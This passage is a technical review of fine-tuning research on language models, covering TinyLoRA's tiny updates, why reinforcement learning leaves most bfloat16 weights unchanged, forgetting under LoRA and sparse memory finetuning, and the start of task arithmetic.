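| Experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Trained numbers | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Gain |
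|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, trained on GSM8K | 13 | 76% | 91% | 15 |
| Morris and colleagues, trained on MATH | 13 | 88.2% | 91.8% | 3.6 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, trained on MATH | 4 | 90.9% | 91.3% | 0.4 |

The final scores are within a point of one another, but the gains range from almost nothing to 15 points because the starting scores differ. A model can start with a low score because the prompt doesn't suit it, the length limit is tight, or the marking program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Training then raises the score by adapting the model to these conditions, which can be mistaken for better mathematics. The 15-point gain may be real under that test's conditions, but it is poor evidence of how much training 13 numbers can improve a model's mathematics.

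The other benchmarks in the MATH-trained runs are more convincing because they left more room for improvement. Across six sets of problems, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, to 53.2% with 196 and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Thirteen numbers therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, though on the 3-billion-weight model 16 numbers gave less than a third. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained numbers to come close to full fine-tuning, and they predict that a handful may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights.

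### Do the results hold outside Qwen?

In October 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families. They trained one to four parameters per model, shared by all the adapted matrices. Reinforcement learning changed the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points.

One possible reason is a lack of useful feedback, although there was enough for a larger adapter to learn from. These three models solved only 1 to 3% of their training problems at first. In at least 90% of the groups of four answers, all four received the same mark, almost always "wrong", so the trainer had nothing to compare. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32, trained with the same kind of feedback, still raised Llama's GSM8K score by 18.9 points and Mistral's by 19.4.

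Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries a set of values, counts how many problems the model solves and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next set. It did better than reinforcement learning on some Qwen models, but on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek it gained no more than 2.7 points on the two main tests. Two very different search methods found little improvement on these last three, which suggests that the small random sets of directions didn't contain a useful update for them.

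This wasn't an exact replication, because Morris and colleagues let different groups of matrices have their own numbers, tested many learning rates and used 13 numbers for their headline result. They also reported that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, though it reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500, so the two papers' results for Llama largely agree. The newer results mainly show how much the headline result depended on Qwen, whose developers trained it on data chosen to improve its mathematics. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems before.

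### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning can elicit an ability the model already has, so that the model uses it more often or more reliably, or it can teach the model knowledge or a skill it lacks. Both raise test scores, but they need updates of very different sizes.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs, and that training their 13 numbers mostly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Results from Kulkarni and colleagues on the Qwen2.5-7B base model support this. The model solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when it sampled each token at random according to its probabilities, but 88.0% when it always took the most probable token. Training four numbers with reinforcement learning raised the first score by 6.9 points and lowered the second by 1.3. The model mostly became more consistent on problems it could already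 solve.

An even clearer case is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 41.5% when it always took the most probable token. Bayesian optimisation of just two numbers added 27.3 points. Part of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself until it reached its length limit. That fix is useful, but it didn't require the model to learn any arithmetic.

Elicitation also helps to explain a result that doesn't fit the contrast between rich supervised data and sparse rewards. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained an ordinary LoRA model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a student model with a TinyLoRA update. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave feedback on every token. Although this feedback contains far more than one bit per answer, the student earned 10% higher training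 rewards on mathematics than TinyLoRA did with reinforcement learning alone.

The full procedure, which also compressed the trained numbers, kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. So tiny updates can learn from detailed feedback. Supervised examples may be harder for tiny updates to learn from, because the update has to reproduce someone else's unfamiliar wording as well as improve the answers.

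Very small updates also have less room to memorise their training problems, and Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If an update takes C bits to store and training used m problems, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true accuracy is below its training accuracy by no more than about

√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

This simplified form assumes many sampled answers per problem. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the margin is about 10 percentage points. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit numbers, the margin far exceeds 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing, although such an adapter may generalise well in practice. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

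A developer can look for an existing ability by sampling many answers from the model before fine-tuning. If some are correct for the right reasons, a small update may be enough to make such answers common. But a tiny update's failure doesn't prove the ability is missing, since Llama and Mistral improved by almost 20 points once the adapter was large enough.

Small updates are much more limited when learning new facts. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so a directory of 10,000 contains about 332,000 bits. An update of thirteen 16-bit parameters can store only 208 bits, or at most six of those phone numbers, whatever the training method.

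## Why does reinforcement learning change so few weights?

Very small adapters can be enough for reinforcement learning, partly because a right-or-wrong mark carries little information. Reinforcement learning also leaves most weights unchanged when nothing restricts the update. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten models with their starting points and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. The DeepSeek mathematics model described earlier had the lowest figure.

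Seven algorithms produced these models. Some, such as PPO and GRPO, train on answers the current model has just written, while others, such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), learn from stored pairs of better and worse answers. Short training can't fully explain the sparsity, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of weights unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning reached nearly every matrix in every layer.

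Separate runs from the same base model tended to change the same weights. The table shows the overlap between each pair of runs as a share of the weights changed in the run that changed fewer.

| What differed between the two runs | Shared weights | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model with the same data and settings, updating only the weights that had changed by the end of the full run. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights finished within 0.00001 of their values in the full run. With PRIME, an algorithm that also scores the steps of a solution, 90.5% did. The retrained models scored higher than those from the full runs, by an average of 1.6 points with DPO and 2.4 with PRIME.

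This close match is less surprising because the mask came from the end of the same run and therefore froze only weights that would have ended close to their starting values. The experiment also had no random mask of the same size for comparison.

### A stricter count

Most developers now store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. The earlier study's tolerance of 0.00001 works well for weights above about 0.002, where the smallest possible change in the stored value is larger than the tolerance. But it can miss changes in smaller weights, so a weight could double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 and still count as unchanged.

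Even by the stricter count, reinforcement learning left far more of the weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning did (36% to 92%, compared with 0.6% to 18.8%). But in the lowest case, a 1.5-billion-weight model, nearly two thirds of the weights changed, which is too many to call "a small subnetwork". The two studies looked at different models, so the stricter count may not explain all of the difference between their figures.

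### How rounding hides small changes

Bfloat16 keeps about eight significant binary digits. Between 1/64 (0.0156) and 1/32 (0.0313), it has 128 evenly spaced values, 0.000122 apart. A weight near 0.02 that starts on one of these values shows a change only once it has moved more than half that distance, about 0.00006. Near 0.001 the values are much closer together, so a change of 0.000004 is enough.

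Training steps in reinforcement learning are often smaller than this. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, because it divides the average gradient by the gradient's usual size. The weight near 0.02 would therefore need about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed, while the weight near 0.001 might need only two.

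Training programs usually add up these small steps in a 32-bit master copy of the weights, then round that copy to bfloat16 for the model's calculations. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, its steps may never add up to enough to change the rounded value. Without a master copy, rounding can erase each small step before the next one is added. Training directly in bfloat16 therefore needs larger learning rates, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

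Across five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights didn't change. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats during reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion weights:

| Number format | Weights that changed in an average step |
|---|---|
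| 32-bit master copy | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit, with finer spacing than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| Bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 0.07% |

These figures describe single steps, and many more weights change over a whole run. Still, they rule out the explanation that most weights receive no gradient. Mukherjee and colleagues described 72% of the weights in their PRIME run as never updated, but that can only be true of the stored values. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

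Rounding may also explain part of the overlap between runs. Small weights are less likely to have their updates rounded away, whatever the task. The chance figures in the first table are based on all weights being equally likely to change, so they probably understate the overlap between two unrelated updates.

The optimizer also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW, a common version of Adam, with plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale each weight's gradient. On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and plain gradient descent only 0.01%, though the two models' average scores on six benchmarks were almost equal (55.6 and 55.8). This is probably because Adam enlarges small steps that rounding would otherwise erase.

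### Learning from the model's own answers

The type of training data affects sparsity even without reinforcement learning. In the 2025 study, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. Some of these comparisons use released models whose other settings also differ, so they don't perfectly isolate the effect of the data.

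*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation, the teacher-and-student method described earlier with TinyLoRA, also produces small, sparse updates. The teacher gives feedback on every token, so a shortage of information can't be the main cause of the sparsity.

A better explanation is that on-policy training needs to change the model less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that it adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives fairly often. Among the many ways to solve a task, it therefore tends to find one that keeps the output probabilities close to the original model's. Supervised examples can instead train the model to give answers it would almost never have written.

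### The geometric account

Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same base model but used different data and algorithms, and found that the changes formed similar stripes in the weight matrices. Small steps and rounding don't fully explain where these visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates": on-policy training keeps each step small, the structure of the pretrained model steers it, and rounding hides the smallest changes.

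The second gate concerns each matrix's strongest directions, which TinyLoRA selects with a singular value decomposition. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only these directions and called the largest entries of the rebuilt matrix its principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict. It also barely rotated the strongest directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more.

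A standard theorem explains part of this. If an update of size ‖ΔW‖ is added to a matrix, and the weakest of its k strongest directions exceeds the next one in strength by γ, then

sin(angle of rotation) ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / γ

With a gap of 2 and an update of size 0.1, the top directions can rotate by at most about 3 degrees. But this is true of any small update, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning avoids the principal weights. The evidence for that claim comes from experiments.

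In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of two attention layers without changing the model's output. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed in training and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights determine where changes appear. However, the rotation also altered the size of individual weights, which affects which changes rounding hides, so the experiment can't separate the effect of geometry from the effect of weight size.

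They also trained different halves of a 1.5-billion-weight model. After 500 steps, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 58.6 with all weights trained, 55.4 with only the principal half and 56.9 with only the other half. The other half did better than the principal half, as predicted, but only by 1.5 points. TinyLoRA improved Qwen by training only along each matrix's strongest directions, which also shows that reinforcement learning can work in those directions.

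### The Fisher bound

In September 2026, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, proposed an explanation based on how sensitive the model's output is to each weight. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let hᵢ be the slope of log π(y|x) as weight i changes. The weight's Fisher information is the average squared slope over the model's own answers:

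Fᵢ = E[hᵢ²]

The bound follows in three steps:

1. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so hᵢ averages zero over the model's own answers to any prompt.
2. The expected gradient in reinforcement learning is gᵢ = E[r hᵢ], where r is the reward. Since hᵢ averages zero, subtracting the prompt's average reward r̄ makes no difference, and gᵢ = E[(r − r̄)hᵢ].
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square values:

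|gᵢ| ≤ √E[(r − r̄)²] × √Fᵢ

The first factor, the signal scale, is √(p(1 − p)) when the reward is 0 or 1 and the model solves a share p of its attempts at each problem. This is never more than 0.5, so a weight with Fᵢ = 0.0001 has an expected gradient of at most 0.005.

The same bound applies to supervised fine-tuning, but the signal is w − 1, where w is the answer's probability in the training examples divided by its probability under the model. If an answer's probability is 10% in the examples and 0.1% under the model, w is 100, and this answer alone raises the signal scale above 3. Unfamiliar examples can therefore produce large gradients even for weights with low Fisher information.

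Many weights have low Fisher information because each one affects the likely next tokens in similar ways. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "She drank a cup of", where a weight that favours liquids might raise the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally, so the model's preference between them wouldn't change. In their measurements, the average Fisher information per token was 16% of what it would have been if all tokens were equally likely, and it fell to 4% during training.

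To test whether the score finds useful weights, they estimated it from 800 ungraded answers by Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The top 1% of weights by Fisher information included 47.4% of the top 1% by gradient size. They then trained only the highest-scoring weights for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, keeping the mask fixed throughout. The base model scored 22.65% on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. The table averages four training runs per mask.

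| Weights trained | Score with Fisher mask | Score with random mask | Share of full gain with Fisher mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.41% | 23.90% | 85.21% |
| 1% | 55.03% | 31.07% | 95.90% |
| 5% | 56.01% | 47.59% | 98.82% |
| 100% | 56.41% | 56.41% | 100% |

The Fisher masks work, but the random masks may have been at a disadvantage. Every run used the same learning rate, 0.0000005, although Xu and Zhang had found that very sparse random masks need much larger rates. The two kinds of mask also weren't matched in how many weights they chose from each matrix, so part of the Fisher masks' advantage may come from choosing better matrices. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that random sparse subnetworks are enough for reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

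### Which explanations fit together?

Most of these explanations describe different stages of the same process. On-policy data limits how much the model has to change, the learning rate and optimizer set the size of each step, and rounding determines which steps change the stored weights.

The Fisher bound applies better to plain gradient descent than to Adam. With plain gradient descent, a small gradient means a small step. Adam rescales gradients, so a weight with a consistently tiny gradient can move almost as far as one with a large gradient. The bound also covers only the expected gradient at one step, and doesn't predict the total change after thousands of noisy steps.

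The geometric and Fisher accounts conflict more directly. Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a proxy for the directions in which a small change most alters the model's behaviour, and recommend freezing those weights. Fisher information also measures sensitivity, but Zhang and colleagues get their best results by training the most sensitive weights. Both accounts could be right if principal weights are a poor measure of sensitivity, or if a sensitive weight can improve the model through changes too small to appear in bfloat16. Neither paper compares the two kinds of mask on the same model.

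### Sparse change and the location of a skill

Which weights count as changed depends partly on the number format and the optimizer, so the changed weights are not necessarily where the new skill is stored. On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed hundreds of times as many weights as plain gradient descent, but both reached about the same score. TinyLoRA improved Qwen's mathematics with an update that alters nearly every weight in the adapted matrices, even though it trained only 13 numbers.

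Two runs can change the same weights in different ways, so overlap between runs doesn't settle the question either. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging models trained with reinforcement learning, found that two models' updates were nearly perpendicular in every layer. Knowing the direction of one update would therefore barely help predict the direction of the other.

As in the earlier tests of random masks, other sets of weights can work. In the Fisher experiment, even random 5% masks achieved about 74% of the full gain.

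The changed weights contain only the difference between the model before and after training. Restoring their old values would undo the training but leave the base model's abilities intact. The trained model still relies on the unchanged weights for everything from reading the question to doing the arithmetic.

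## Do smaller updates prevent forgetting?

Even an update that leaves most of a model's weights unchanged can damage its earlier abilities, because the model also uses the changed weights to answer questions it could already answer.

Researchers commonly measure forgetting with HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge. Some instead measure perplexity on general text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log loss, so a perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

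Average scores can hide losses. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-choice questions correctly both before and after training, but 10 right answers have become wrong and 10 wrong ones right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts such flips question by question and subtracts those that guessing would produce. A guess is wrong three times out of four, so the 30 wrong answers suggest that about 10 of the 70 right ones were lucky guesses. At its overall error rate of 30%, the model would miss about 3 of those 10 guesses after training, so 7 of the 10 losses count as forgetting.

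### Why shared weights cause forgetting

Consider one matrix W and one new training example, which reaches the matrix as a vector x. A step of gradient descent adds a rank-1 matrix uxᵀ to W, where u is the change that training wants in the output. An old input z then gets a different output too:

(W + uxᵀ)z = Wz + (x·z)u

If x and z both have length 1 and x·z is 0.6, the output for z moves 60% as far as the output for x. The output for z stays the same only if z is perpendicular to x, which is unlikely when the two texts share grammar and common words. The update therefore affects almost every input, even though it has the lowest possible rank.

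The overlap between tasks can matter more than the LoRA rank. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found nearly the same amount of forgetting at every rank from 1 to 32 when the tasks used sufficiently different directions, although the results varied more on real benchmarks.

### LoRA's early advantage

In 2024, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, using the best learning rate found for each method. It measured forgetting by the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the model averaged 61.7% with rank-256 LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. But it solved fewer HumanEval programming problems with LoRA, 22.4% compared with 26.3%.

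Learning less can by itself reduce forgetting, so it is most useful to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning where they learned equally well. When trained on programming instructions, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval (49.8% and 49.7%) and forgot less. When trained on mathematics instructions, it forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning, which offered a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

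### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for a cause in the weights of the same Llama models and of RoBERTa, a small, older model. They used singular value decomposition to find each weight matrix's strongest directions before and after training. After full fine-tuning, nearly all of the ten strongest directions matched directions in the base model. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none in the base model. Shuttleworth and colleagues called these intruder dimensions.

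A direction is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. Such a direction can exist even when the original vectors span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the original singular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 (about 0.016) with each of them.

LoRA produces intruders because it concentrates its whole update in at most r directions. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculated from the base weights how strong a new direction must be to become an intruder. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B spread its update over roughly 385 directions, and even the strongest was far below that threshold.

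To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each trained matrix:

W′ = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Here ΔW is the LoRA update, u and v are the intruder's output and input directions, and σ is its strength. λ scales that strength, so a value of 1 leaves the intruder unchanged and 0 removes it. For a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead made forgetting worse.

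*VeFA* (2025) argues that the cosine similarity between singular vectors can fall without any loss of knowledge. That is a good reason not to measure forgetting by counting intruders. But the weakening experiment measured the model's predictions directly, so its result doesn't depend on how one interprets the cosines.

A developer may be able to reduce forgetting without finding the intruders. With default settings, a rank-256 adapter raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 4.71. Xie and Alanwar reduced this rise to 1.77 by capping the adapter's strength in each matrix according to their thresholds, and a uniform reduction of similar size worked about as well. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise to 1.12, and the model scored 68.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 64.6% with the original adapter. Halving the rate made little difference on Qwen2.5-7B, which had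 forgotten little with the default settings.

### Training on one task after another

When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a single task, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when the two were equally accurate, but it forgot more at high learning rates. They then trained the model on six tasks in succession, merging the LoRA adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model. The LoRA models with the lowest ranks had the most intruder dimensions and forgot the most.

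A similar experiment with BERT seems to contradict this. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But the final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Since LoRA lost almost nothing, it must have ended lower because it learned the tasks much less well, which also left it with less to forget.

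Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task, which avoids the build-up that merging causes. But this requires a way to choose the right adapter for each request, and separate adapters don't help a model that has to accumulate knowledge in one place.

### Updating a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to give new knowledge its own place inside the model. They replaced the MLP in one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory layer, a table of one million slots, and pretrained the model with it. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. Adding new knowledge takes three steps:

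1. **Look up.** The layer turns each token's vector into queries and compares them with the keys. Each of its four heads picks the 32 best-matching slots and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches.
2. **Score.** The program counts how often the current batch uses each slot and compares this with 1,000 batches of general pretraining text.
3. **Update.** Training changes the values of only the top-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment. The other slots still contribute to the output but stay frozen, as does the rest of the model.

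The score comes from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score(i) = (slot i's share of lookups in this batch) × ln[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

N is the number of background batches, and nᵢ is how many of them use slot i. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of the lookups in a batch and appears in 999 of the 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.01 × ln(1001/1000), or about 0.00001. A second slot accounts for 0.1% of the lookups but appears in 9 background batches, so its score is 0.001 × ln(1001/10), or about 0.0046. The second slot scores much higher, although the batch uses it a tenth as often. The first slot probably handles something general, such as grammar, which training should leave alone.

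Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, and scored its answers with F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answers. The F1 score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

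These drops are relative to a low starting point. The ordinary model's F1 was only about 0.14, judging by runs that barely changed it, so an 89% drop is a loss of roughly 0.12. Batches about a single fact are also especially hard for ordinary fine-tuning. In a second experiment with more varied text from Wikipedia, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned as much as the memory method but still forgot more.

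The methods also used different optimizers: plain gradient descent for sparse memory, and AdamW for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues report that sparse memory still forgot less when all three used AdamW. LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less with plain gradient descent, but they also learned less. The scoring rule helped too, since choosing the most-used slots without the background comparison led to more forgetting. These checks are good evidence for the method on factual questions in a small model that had a memory layer from the start.

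### Adding memory to an existing model

Most available models have no memory layers. Four researchers at the University of Michigan added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct in two studies. The first, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), replaced the MLPs in three layers, retrained the new parts on general conversations and then taught the model trivia. The model learned quickly with the sparse method, while full fine-tuning made it worse at mathematics. But the model also learned little trivia with full fine-tuning, which suggests poor training settings. The study didn't include LoRA.

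The same researchers ran a more informative comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained on 60,000 questions from a four-choice medical exam and tested forgetting with Wikipedia text and trivia questions. The main version kept the original MLPs and added memory beside them. In the table, "TF-IDF" is the original rule for choosing memory slots and "KL" is an alternative. "Adjustable" means that training could also change how strongly the memory affects the output.

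| Method | Medical exam | Perplexity (lower is better) | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Added memory, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, KL, adjustable | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| MLPs replaced by memory, KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

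With the KL rule, the model with added memory forgot very little but gained only 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. With the original TF-IDF rule, it gained only 0.2 points. Among the three versions with added memory, the one that learned the most also lost the most trivia. Replacing the MLPs was worse than LoRA on all three measures, so part of the damage came from putting memory into a model trained without it.

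These results give less reason to expect that adding memory to any existing model will bring the benefit Lin and colleagues found. They don't contradict that earlier finding, because the model, the task and the way of adding memory all differed. The added memory also made this model about 10% larger, so it takes more storage.

### Comparing methods at equal learning

We can't tell from the table whether sparse memory protects old knowledge better or simply learns less. Gupta and colleagues used one learning rate for each method, so we don't know how much LoRA would have forgotten if they had trained it at a lower rate and it had gained only 2.5 points, as sparse memory did.

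A fairer comparison is to train models with each method under many different settings and plot learning against forgetting. The best models from each method form a curve called a Pareto frontier, along which more learning means more forgetting. One method is clearly better only if its curve shows less forgetting at the same level of learning. Lin and colleagues made this comparison on trivia, varying the learning rate for full fine-tuning, several settings for LoRA, and the number of slots and learning rate for sparse memory. Sparse memory showed less forgetting at the same level of learning, which is stronger evidence than the 89%, 71% and 11% figures.

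LoRA does less well in some comparisons of this kind. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the 2024 pattern when it used only the learning rate that gave the best learning. When it also considered lower rates, full fine-tuning could learn more and forget less than LoRA. The published curves include GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the result may not hold for current models.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared full fine-tuning and LoRA on Qwen2.5-1.5B when both had learned nearly the same amount. On a set of medical questions, full fine-tuning gained 191 correct answers and lost 264, while LoRA gained 193 and lost 286. Their losses were also similar on three other question sets. The paper tested only one LoRA setup, on the attention matrices alone, so LoRA might do better with other settings.

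The learning rate alone can greatly affect forgetting. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), ordinary supervised training on mathematics lowered a model's instruction-following score from 73.9 to 54.4. At a quarter of the learning rate and the same batch size, the score fell only to 68.9, while the average on two competition-mathematics tests was 21.9% instead of 22.6%. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found the same trade-off on Llama-3.1-8B and recommends choosing settings by their combined effect on new and old tasks. Researchers who tune only for the new task will tend to choose a higher rate and may blame the resulting forgetting on the method.

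*InstructReplay* (2026) combines learning and forgetting into one score by subtracting the average decline on five general benchmarks from the percentage of new facts learned. A method that leaves the model unchanged therefore scores zero, even though it causes no forgetting. The paper also reports the largest single decline, because an average can hide serious damage to one skill. The five benchmarks cover only some of what can change, and they may miss a loss of safety behaviour.

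### Staying close to the model's own answers

*RL's Razor* offers a different explanation of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that it depends on how far training moves the model's output probabilities, rather than on how many weights change. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model π₀ and the trained model π:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

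The sum runs over the possible answers y to a prompt x, and the result is averaged over prompts from the new task. Suppose a question has two correct wordings and one wrong answer:

| Model | Wording A | Wording B | Wrong answer | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After update 1 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.18 |
| After update 2 | 5% | 91% | 4% | 1.51 |

Both updates raise accuracy from 80% to 96%, but update 2 changes the model much more because it also reverses the model's preference between the wordings. Supervised training on examples that all use wording B pushes the model towards update 2. Reinforcement learning that rewards both wordings equally does not push the model to reverse that preference, so it tends towards update 1.

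Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. In these experiments, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

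A small image network trained to tell odd digits from even ones allowed a more thorough test of the idea. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing, while three measures of the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on which answers the training encourages, rather than on whether it uses reinforcement learning.

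The number of changed weights did not explain the difference, because training with 32-bit numbers removed the sparsity without affecting performance.

Supervised training on the model's own answers can give some of the same protection. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that using fresh answers from the current model at each pass through the data could greatly reduce forgetting, but that answers collected once from the starting model weren't enough. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that mixing the model's own harmless outputs into other training data recovered most of the lost ability.

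On-policy training doesn't prevent all forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a model may stop solving some training problems while it learns others. If it no longer produces any correct answer to a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward and can't restore the skill. They collected successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. A Llama model learning to program fell an average of 12.4 points below its best earlier success rate on each problem with the original order, and 4.3 points with the shuffled one. Replay, which mixes earlier successes back into training, also reduced this forgetting.

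*RL's Razor* also doesn't easily explain the sparse memory results. All three methods had to make the same new facts likely, which should have required similar changes to the model's answers about those facts, yet they caused very different amounts of forgetting. LoRA and full fine-tuning may have changed other probabilities more, but only measuring the divergence could settle that. It is also plausible that the location of a change matters when the knowledge is new. A model can't learn an unfamiliar phone number from its own answers if it never produces the right digits, so someone has to supply it, and training has to store it somewhere in the weights.

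## Can separately trained updates be combined?

Teaching a model one task after another can make it forget the earlier ones. Developers can instead train a separate copy of the same base model on each skill and then combine the updates by arithmetic on the weights. Combining them takes no further training and doesn't require the original data.

### Adding and subtracting updates

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Adding it back gives a new model:

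θ_new = θ_base + λτ

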